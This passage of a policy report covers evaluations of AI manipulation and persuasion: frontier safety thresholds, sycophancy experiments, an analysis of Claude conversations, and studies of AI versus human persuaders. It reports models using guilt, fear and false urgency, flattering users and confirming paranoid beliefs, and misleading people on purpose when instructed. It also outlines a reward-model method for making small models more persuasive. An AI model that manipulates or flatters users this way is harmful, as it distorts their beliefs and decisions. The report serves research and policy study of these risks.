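The model had by far its largest effect in finance. Of the participants who initially preferred the other fund, 35% flipped after reading the cards, compared with 62% after talking to the non-explicitly steered model and 65% after talking to the explicitly steered one. The shares who staked their bonus were 52%, 60% and 62% respectively. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation may simply have helped people understand the technical details better than cards did. If so, part of the effect came from better explanation, although the model explained only one side.

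In public policy, the model changed beliefs and got more people to sign petitions. Donations rose only from 12% to 15%, which could be due to chance.

In health, the non-explicitly steered model strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. The researchers suspect that its built-in caution about medical topics made it stick closely to its instructions. The cards were also unusually persuasive. They were written as focus group reviews, and 46% of people who initially preferred the other supplement switched after reading them.

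The low health figures therefore partly reflect the comparison. An odds ratio measures the gap between a model and a set of cards, and better cards can narrow that gap. The study has no group that talked to a human persuader, so it can't show whether the model is more manipulative than a salesman or a canvasser.

The effects on behaviour are also smaller than those on beliefs almost everywhere, which matters for a threshold that requires both.

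Results differed by country on every measure in every subject. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants mostly resembled each other. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely to act but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their beliefs on policy and to donate.

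Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one country may not hold in another. That is sensible, but these tests support it only indirectly, because they pool participants who talked to the model with those who read the cards. The tests show that Indian participants responded differently to the whole exercise. To show that the model itself has more influence in India, the researchers would have to compare its advantage over the cards between countries.

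### Tactics and their effect

The researchers also used a second AI model as a judge to look for manipulative tactics in every reply in the policy experiments. The judge looked for eight of them:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- blaming or disparaging an out-group
- making users doubt their surroundings, such as the news media
- making users doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
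- false urgency or scarcity

It found at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, where the model had a persuasive goal but nobody had asked for manipulative tactics. In a separate set of simulated conversations, where the model only had to help a user decide, the rate was 1.9%.

These rates depend on how accurate the judge is. It agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples but with human raters on only 57% of hard ones. Small differences between rates therefore mean little, but a gap as wide as 30.3% versus 8.8% is probably real.

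In the policy experiments, the explicitly steered model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often, yet it did not do significantly better on any of the four outcomes. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in beliefs and behaviour, while blaming an out-group and sowing doubt about the user's surroundings correlated with more belief change. These correlations may not be causal, since the model may have turned to fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested, and they revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

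In finance, however, explicit steering worked significantly better than non-explicit steering at strengthening beliefs, and in health it worked significantly better for both kinds of belief change. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy experiments, because they had validated the judge only there, so it is unclear whether the tactics caused these differences. The evidence does support their main conclusion, that propensity can't stand in for efficacy and developers should measure both.

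### How the results became a verdict

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out in November 2025, four months before the nine experiments. It describes a smaller study of 610 British participants, in which 421 used a chatbot and 189 read cards. The behaviour measures were a petition and a donation, as in the later policy experiments. The chatbot was instructed to persuade and given a set of manipulative tactics it could choose to use.

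Google DeepMind's verdict was "CCL not reached", where CCL stands for critical capability level. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the cards on most measures, but it did not do significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its results "did not near alert thresholds". Under the framework, that was enough for the company to treat the manipulation risk as acceptable.

The company sets an alert threshold slightly below a critical capability level, so that a model doesn't cross the level unnoticed between two assessments. Staff can base the threshold on test results, expert judgement and other information. If a model crosses it, they investigate how close the model is to the critical level and plan a response. If the model is still far from that level, they may move the threshold.

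In the cybersecurity tests in the same report, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges and crossed the alert threshold. The company then relied on 13 challenges that were more realistic, of which the model solved none from start to finish, and concluded that it was still below the level. The report explains what set off this alert and why the company discounted it, but its section on manipulation gives no threshold and doesn't explain how staff chose one.

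Google DeepMind based its verdict mainly on efficacy and gave little weight to propensity, because it considers the framework's purpose to be addressing outcome harms. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when instructed to persuade and when it only had to help a simulated user decide. The company saw no sign that this made the model more effective and promised to keep monitoring it. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails. On that view, the increase was a step backwards that the threshold did not capture.

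The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro is also weak evidence. A study with 421 people talking to each model would miss a real gap of five percentage points more often than not. If several successive models each improved by that much, each might still not differ significantly from the one before. A low enough fixed alert threshold would guard against this.

The choice of subject is a bigger problem. Google DeepMind based its published verdict on results from a single country, on the kind of question where the later study found moderate effects. The same model had much larger effects in finance, and Akbulut and colleagues warn against generalising from one subject or country to another. The company may have had other results in November, but it didn't report any.

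Even the finance results wouldn't necessarily change the verdict. Raising the share of people who switch funds from 35% to 62% is a substantial change of belief in the ordinary sense, and finance is a high-stakes context. But participants divided hypothetical money, and the level also requires a reasonable expectation of severe harm. The experiments test for belief change in high-stakes contexts, but whether to expect severe harm is a matter of expert judgement, and Google DeepMind has not published its reasoning on that question for manipulation.

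Outside testers also gave the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. The tests measured how readily the model helps with harmful requests, but not how persuasive it is.

### What remains undisclosed

The undisclosed alert threshold is the most important gap. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro was far below the threshold or whether the threshold was very high. They also don't know whether it is an odds ratio, a percentage or a panel's judgement. The company could disclose it without helping anyone misuse the model, since a number such as "an odds ratio of 5 in any tested subject" contains no instructions for manipulating people.

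Google DeepMind also hasn't published a list of the contexts it considers high-stakes, a figure for severe harm, or the names of its outside testers. Akbulut and colleagues say their study leaves out mental health, companionship and romance. People may be especially open to influence in these settings.

Less is public about later models. The framework requires a full assessment before the first general release of each new frontier model, which would include Gemini 4 Argon, announced in September 2026. Later versions of the same model need one only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the original justification. The company may also skip the assessment for small, private releases that it considers low-risk. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's web page for full safety reports listed only Gemini 3 Pro, although it also referred readers to summaries in its model cards.

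### Thresholds elsewhere

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, assesses seven risk areas, including persuasion and manipulation. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits that no model should cross. A model in the green zone is fit for routine use, one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and one in the red zone calls for a halt. In its 2025 assessment, the laboratory placed most models in the yellow zone for persuasion because they influenced people effectively. It placed none in the red zone.

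Google DeepMind also found that its model influenced people, but it has no yellow zone for manipulation, so the model passed. The Shanghai scheme seems better suited to a risk that is already measurable but not yet severe, as long as the yellow zone leads to real precautions. If nearly every model is in that zone, developers may come to treat it as normal.

xAI signed the EU code's safety chapter, so it needs a tier for manipulation too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares eight developers with the code, uses the Risk Management Framework that xAI published on 20 August 2025. The closest threshold in that framework concerns lying. xAI's condition for release is that the model lies less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. This is a poor substitute for a manipulation threshold. A model could pass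 while making a very persuasive one-sided case, or fail by telling lies that nobody believes.

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for a hypothetical developer that wants to follow the EU code. The draft gives companies little help in defining a manipulation tier. In the August 2025 version, a model reaches the cyber tier if it solves half of the hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours and such attacks would cost no more than hiring human experts. The weapons tier mentions attacks that kill more than 100 people. The harmful manipulation tier is an ellipsis for the developer to fill in, and the November version still has a note that developers should define a measurable tier.

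To guard against manipulation, METR does suggest that developers publish a model's instructions, monitor its conversations, work with the platforms that use it, and avoid training it to influence users' opinions covertly. Deciding at what level of ability these precautions become necessary seems harder than listing them. METR's two example tests are persuasion studies of written arguments and propaganda articles, while the code puts particular emphasis on conversations.

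One of the November version's tiers does mention persuasion, but under loss of control. METR counts "extreme and/or superhuman" ability in a field such as cybersecurity or persuasion as one sign that a model could sabotage its own developer. A company using the template could therefore have to respond to a superhumanly persuasive model because of the danger to its own staff, before it had set a persuasion threshold to protect everyone else.

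## The view that lists miss gradual harm to how people form beliefs

The European drafters, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagree about manipulation, but they mostly picture someone who uses a model to influence other people. Some researchers think the larger danger could arise without such a person or any particular event. In their view, assistants flatter their users and so confirm their mistakes. People leave more of their judgement to AI systems, and because millions consult the same few systems, their beliefs grow more alike. Governments and companies also come to depend less on what people think.

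### How beliefs could go wrong with nobody steering them

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes how one conversation could change what a group thinks. A citizen asks an assistant whether a public policy is justified, feels better informed and accepts the premises of the answer. She uses its framing when she discusses the policy with other people. Eventually she adopts the values behind that framing, and as others do the same, opinion in the group shifts. No step involves a lie or a plan, and she may well believe she reached her view on her own.

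*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording takes the place of checking whether a claim is true. A fluent answer that shows no doubt or conflicting evidence gives readers a conclusion without requiring them to judge it. On this account, even a correct answer may do harm, because readers get less practice at telling good answers from bad ones.

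Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make the most far-reaching version of the case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that the economy, culture and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes, labour and military service has to keep them reasonably educated and content, even if its rulers care little about them. If AI did most of the work, that need would disappear. Voting and consumer choice would also count for less, because people would have less to bargain with.

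The argument about culture bears most directly on belief. Harmful ideas have always spread, but until now they have needed people to pass them on, so an ideology that ruined its believers tended to die out with their communities. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss things could keep an idea in circulation however much it harms people. Societies learn to resist dangerous ideas slowly, as they did with spam email, and AI systems could try out new variants faster than that.

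Each change would make the others harder to resist. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of their profit on shaping public opinion and policy, and a state funded by taxes from those companies would have little reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly in extinction, without any sudden jump in AI abilities or any AI system that seeks power.

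This argument is about incentives, and few measurements support its later steps. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume, sometimes without stating it, that AI progress continues uninterrupted. If progress stopped at the level of a good assistant, states would still need their citizens. But the worries about flattery and dependence would remain, because they concern assistants people already use.

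### What happens in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, from one week in December 2025, for early signs of disempowerment. Anthropic researchers worked on the study with two people who had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

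A small AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It mainly rated the *potential* for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do.

| What the ratings showed | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
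| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had taken an action at odds with her values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis | About 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any type, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software | Below 1% |

Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them.

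In the worst cases, the assistant agreed with people who thought that relatives or intelligence agencies were watching them, sometimes with words such as "CONFIRMED", and they returned with larger claims. It rarely made things up. Most users in these conversations sought the validation and built on it. Some later ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators, and most of those who had adopted such beliefs expressed no regret.

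In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of positive ratings than average, except when users showed that they had acted against their own values, often with regret. The share of conversations with such potential rose in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The rise coincided with new Claude models, but Sharma and colleagues can't separate the models' effect from other possible causes, such as users becoming more willing to confide in an assistant.

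The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. More than 95% of the AI ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale the AI could still have rated a moderate case as severe. If it wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The study also misses cases, because the first filter dropped about a tenth of the relevant conversations and people who later regret following an assistant's advice may never tell the assistant. The study is much better evidence that the pattern exists than of how common it is, and it covers only one company's users.

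### Experiments on flattery

Records of real use can't show whether an assistant changed someone's mind or merely agreed with it, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models, which affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

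In the most realistic experiment, 800 Americans described a real quarrel from their own lives to a model that either affirmed their behaviour or disapproved of it. After eight rounds of conversation, people with the affirming model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In other experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply. Whether they thought a person or an AI had written the reply made no significant difference to its influence, although they trusted it less when they thought it came from an AI.

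The comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the other group talked to a model that criticised them, and the criticism may have made them more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which Cheng and Lee co-wrote, did compare flattery with a neutral assistant. In a study of 1,099 people, one flattering conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

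Sycophancy can also mislead through the choice of information, without praise. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) builds on a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. He told people that 2, 4, 6 fit a rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. Many guess "numbers rising by two" and test 8, 10, 12, which fits. But the rule is only that the numbers rise, and only a test such as 1, 2, 10 would reveal the mistake.

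Suppose an assistant knows the user's guess about a rule and supplies more true examples that match it. If the user takes them as a fair sample of what fits the rule, it is rational to grow more confident, because a run of numbers rising by two would be unlikely under a broader rule. In both the paper's experiment and its mathematical model, people become surer of their hypothesis but get no closer to the truth. Fact-checking the assistant's replies one by one would not reveal the problem.

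### Dependence and convergence

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study in which 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or had no assistant. People with the flattering assistant were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from close friends and family, and the gap was 0.37 points smaller than with the neutral assistant on a seven-point scale. People with the flattering assistant were also slightly less satisfied with their real social contacts (5.51 against 5.70) but spent no less time with other people.

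These effects are small, and the flattering assistant did not reduce intellectual humility. The effects are still worth taking seriously because friends and family are the people most likely to tell someone that she is wrong. If she turns to them less often, or finds them less understanding than a machine, she loses a source of correction that could make up for the flattery.

Assistants provide little of that correction themselves. *Althea* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, reports a test by Sturgeon and colleagues in which assistants scored fairly low on correcting misinformation. When a user's question came with a false claim, the typical reply neither repeated the claim nor said it was false. *Althea* also cites an analysis of 250,000 Claude conversations in which the assistant taught the user something in two-thirds of cases. The analysis doesn't show whether people understood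 more afterwards or had let the assistant do the thinking.

The evidence for convergence is weaker. Sharma and colleagues cite two experiments from 2024, by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski and by Padmakumar and He, which suggest that people who work with AI assistants produce more similar ideas and texts. They don't show that people's convictions become more similar. An experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) is a little more relevant, because writing with an opinionated model changed the opinions people expressed. But the claim is about the opinions of a whole population over several years, and none of these studies measured that.

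### Evidence that AI improves beliefs

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the worry about flattery. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger or whether to support a policy. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to flatter them more.

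The ordinary chatbot flattered people, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Their accuracy also improved by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result in advance, 82% expected the opposite. The more flattering chatbot brought people together less, but it did not push them further apart than having no chatbot.

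Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's information outweighed its flattery. Their finding is consistent with that of Cheng and colleagues if the effect depends on the topic. A chatbot has more information about investments than most people and can mention something they have overlooked. In a quarrel with a sister, it has only one side's account, so it can offer little beyond agreement or general advice.

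The result is hard to use against the whole position, however, because people moved closer together about equally in tasks with a correct answer and in tasks without one. When there is no right answer, as with how much to give a stranger, more similar choices are not obviously better. The study compared people with opposite leanings and didn't test whether everyone's answers became more alike, but a pull towards the middle is roughly what people who fear convergence would expect.

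Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had shown that a chatbot can correct firmly held errors. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In follow-up experiments, the effect weakened greatly when the model had to argue without facts. Later work with GPT-4o found that a model can also strengthen people's belief in conspiracy theories when researchers instruct it to.

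These experiments show that an AI system can improve people's beliefs, but the researchers had told the model to disagree. In the Claude data, the people who thought someone was spying on them wanted agreement, and their assistant had no instruction to disagree. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) suggests that AI agents could act as an "epistemic backstop" that protects people from manipulation and deception. Whether they do depends on how developers train them and whether people choose to use them.

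Critics also point out that people have long feared new media. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will weaken memory and give readers the appearance of wisdom without the reality. Later generations worried about novels, radio and television, and societies adapted. Losing a skill need not matter much either. Sharma and colleagues themselves don't consider people disempowered if they use GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars.

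Kulveit and colleagues reply that every earlier medium still needed people to create and pass on its content, whereas AI could replace them in both roles. That difference is real, but it matters much less while people still write most of what they read and argue about. The history of media seems a good reason to distrust predictions of collapse, but smaller harms are still worth looking for, since societies adapted to mass media partly by studying and regulating them.

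### Where the lists stop

Nearly all gradual epistemic harm falls outside the frontier AI risk lists, for a different reason in each case.

| List | What it requires | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| EU code's entry on harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs | Nobody distorts beliefs to reach a goal |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | A single incident with mass casualties or vast damage | The harm builds up across many people and months |
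| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Deaths, injuries or economic damage on a vast scale | Poorer judgement counts only if it leads to losses on that scale |
| Google DeepMind's manipulation level | Misuse by a threat actor | Users ask for the flattery themselves |

The entries on loss of control don't cover gradual harm to how people form beliefs, because they concern a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which people as a whole lose their influence over institutions, even though every model may do what its owner wants.

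Flattery also doesn't depend on frontier capability, which is the basis of all these lists. Cheng and colleagues found it in models as different as GPT-4o and the freely available Llama 3. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 further models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more flattery over time. A law that applies only above a certain amount of training computation would therefore not cover many of the assistants that flatter people. Dependence may increase with capability, since people have more reason to leave their judgement to a model that is usually right.

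The EU code's open-ended search for further risks covers part of this harm, since flattery fits two of its candidate risks, public mental health and false content. But a developer could cite evidence of flattery in older and smaller models to argue that it is not specific to high-impact capabilities and so not systemic. The AI Office could answer that the newest models attract the most users and the most trust. It isn't clear which argument would prevail.

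Dependence fits the candidates less well. A signatory could treat it as a mental health risk if users become unable to cope without the assistant, as a few in the Claude data said they were. Ordinary reliance by people who feel fine about it would probably not qualify. Convergence of beliefs affects society as a whole in the ordinary sense of the phrase, and the closest candidates are freedom of expression and democratic processes. But a developer assesses its own model, and beliefs might converge because several companies' models give similar answers. Institutions losing touch with citizens could also threaten democratic processes, but no single model would be the cause.

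### What a developer could do about it

The most practical objection to listing these harms is that a developer would have nothing definite to do about them, and even some researchers who take the danger seriously lend this objection support. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as an unintentional process that involves many systems and has no single defining event. In its main scenario AI displaces human workers, and it concludes that much of the risk management has to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough.

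The objection is weak for flattery. Cheng and colleagues call flattery a "currently unregulated category of harm" and suggest that regulators could require audits before a model's release, using measures such as how often the model endorses an action that most people would condemn. A company could run that test in a few days, and it could also change how it trains its models. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible replies during training, and found that it did little to discourage disempowering answers.

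Companies may not do this unprompted, because users seem to like flattery up to a point. In the last study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% of 500 people preferred to continue with the flattering assistant after trying all three. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-flattering chatbot less useful than the ordinary one and were somewhat less willing to use it again. Competition might therefore keep flattery near its present level, though it probably won't remove it.

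A rule against flattery would need audits that test how a model affects users' judgement as well as how agreeable it sounds. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people made better decisions with the ordinary chatbot than alone, even though it would do badly in an audit that counted only supportive arguments.

The objection is much stronger for convergence and for institutions. A developer could measure how similar its model's answers are across users, but it isn't clear how similar they should be, since more variety is welcome in answers about how to live but harmful in answers about vaccine doses. And if a finance ministry stops consulting the public because a model predicts people's views well enough, the model may be working as it should. The ministry is responsible for that decision and for reversing it.

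## How far AI systems change people's minds in experiments

The disagreement over whether risk lists should include manipulation starts with how strongly AI systems can persuade people. Leaving it out matters little if a conversation with a chatbot barely changes anyone's mind, but is harder to defend if chatbots are more persuasive than trained professionals. Since 2024, researchers have tested AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people, mostly by having them discuss politics with an AI model for a few minutes.

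### Opinions on policies and candidates

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK rated how far they agreed with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then exchanged messages with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them of that position, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. On average across all the versions the researchers tried, a conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with the control group, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

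Talking to the model also worked better than reading its arguments. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% further than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), an American study, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British study is much larger, so its result deserves more weight.

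Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could also shift support for well-known politicians. Before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked with a chatbot that argued for one of them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The conversations lasted about six minutes. Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump bot moved almost four points towards him, while people who talked to a bot on their own side hardly moved (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Vargiu and Nai put the overall shift at 2 to 3 points (*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). Experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland gave similar results.

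These shifts are much smaller than the British ones, probably because most Americans already had settled views of Trump. Lin and colleagues ran the same kind of test in Massachusetts on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Fewer people had firm opinions about the proposal, and the effect reached double digits.

### What a few points mean

A three-point shift on such a scale is an average over everyone who took part, and doesn't mean that 3% of voters changed sides. Everyone might have moved from 40 to 43, without crossing the midpoint, or one person in ten might have moved from 30 to 60 while the rest stayed put. The second pattern could change the winner of a close race, while the first might change no votes.

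Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point, and they regard the chatbots' 2 to 3 points as a different scale of influence. The comparison is a little loose, because the chatbot figure measures ratings, which can move without changing a person's vote. It also sets one advert seen in passing against several minutes of undivided attention to a chatbot.

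### Chatbots against paid human persuaders

A chatbot is more worrying if it persuades people better than the humans who already do this work. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some earlier comparisons favored models and others favored humans, largely because the studies differed in context. In many of the studies, the human persuaders also had little reason to try hard.

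In the main experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who had to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned bonuses when quiz takers chose the answer they argued for.

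People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right. When the persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 78% with a human and 82% with Claude. When the persuader argued for the wrong one, it fell to 62% with a human and 55% with Claude. Claude was therefore better than humans at both helping and misleading people. In a follow-up, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was significantly better than humans only at misleading people, though the human results used for comparison came from the first experiment.

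Claude's lead over the human persuaders in how often people followed its advice also started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. People who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed it less often afterwards, but catching out a human persuader made no such difference. This is encouraging, but it is fairly easy to notice that a source is wrong about a trivia question, whereas someone who hears a false figure about hospital funding may never find out.

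Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the hardest test so far, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared AI models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of human persuaders, in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human groups included selected laypeople, canvassers and debaters, the best of whom could win up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and half of them had held around 10,000 or more conversations in their careers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

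| Human persuaders | Preparation and basic pay | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | None; £12 an hour | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tenth of a tournament with 1,154 entrants | About 3 hours of practice; £24 an hour | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | Issues 7 days in advance; £140 an hour | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | Chose the issues, with about 8 hours of paid research; £30 an hour | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
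| The same debaters after coaching | Two further 4-hour sessions with the AI; £30 an hour | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

During coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

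The AI also converted more opponents. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

The debaters lost mainly because they were slower. They took around 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI sent 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, its large lead over the coached debaters, who were some of the best arguers in the world, disappeared. The comparison may slightly understate how persuasive people can be, since they couldn't type while waiting for a reply or paste in prepared text, as a campaign worker would.

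### How much of the effect lasts

Much of the change fades within a month. In the 2025 British study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after that time, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect remained in theirs.

In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from their 2026 study again that September, and 2,782 of them rated the same positions five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

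The importance of this decay depends on the persuader's goal. A campaign that reaches people in its last week needs the effect to last only a few days. Someone who hopes to change a country's outlook over several years would get little from a single conversation. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect, and people might tire of the chatbot, as the quiz takers did.

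### Where the persuasive power comes from

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models and their instructions separately, which makes it possible to measure how much each affects persuasion.

| Source | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A company's update of the same model (GPT-4o, August 2024 to March 2025) | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply, added to open models | 2.3 |
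| The same, added to companies' finished models | 0.6 |
| Training on past conversations that had worked | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

Models trained with more computing power are more persuasive, but the gain is small. A line fitted through all the models gives a gain of 1.6 points per tenfold increase in computing power, and the gain was 1.8 points among models to which the researchers gave identical further training. There was no reliable gain among the companies' finished products, since each company trains its models differently after the initial stage. On the fitted line, a model trained with a hundred times the computing power of the 2025 frontier would be only about three points more persuasive.

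Post-training, the further training that shapes how a finished model answers, made more difference. The newer version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points further than the old one, though its makers had presumably not updated it to be more persuasive. The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to create a "reward model" that predicted which reply would change someone's mind most. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and the reward model chose one. Training a model only to imitate successful conversations barely made it more persuasive.

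Prompting was the easiest way to make the models more persuasive. Of the eight strategies the researchers tried, telling the model to offer plenty of facts and evidence worked best. Two techniques that campaigners regard well, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did significantly worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Moral reframing ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing begins by drawing out the listener's views.

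The most surprising result is how little personalisation helped. Giving the models people's opinions, their reasons for holding them, and their age, education and party added 0.4 points to their persuasive effect on average, and never more than one. Fears about AI persuasion often centre on personalised targeting, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports that most scholars believe it is powerful. A chatbot may not need information about a person in advance, because it can respond to whatever they write.

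Most of these levers seem to work by changing the number of factual claims a model makes. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the density of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across conditions. In the 2026 study, the AI made about 37 checkable claims in a normal conversation and about 12 when slowed to human speed. The number of claims predicted persuasiveness for both human and AI persuaders. These are correlations, but the AI also became less persuasive when the researchers slowed it down, which supports the idea that the number of claims matters.

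### Small models trained to persuade

The same reward model technique raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a free Meta model that can run on a good laptop, from about 6 points to about 9. That matched or exceeded the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with modest resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on the largest models.

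That conclusion needs qualifying, because the reward model that chose among the small model's replies was a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Anyone copying the method would also need tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion, which are expensive to collect. A government or a large advertising firm could manage this, but a lone activist probably couldn't. But open models have since improved, and a large one could now serve as the reward model.

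The small model also matched a version of GPT-4o that was nine months old by the end of the study, but the updated version was still much more persuasive.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

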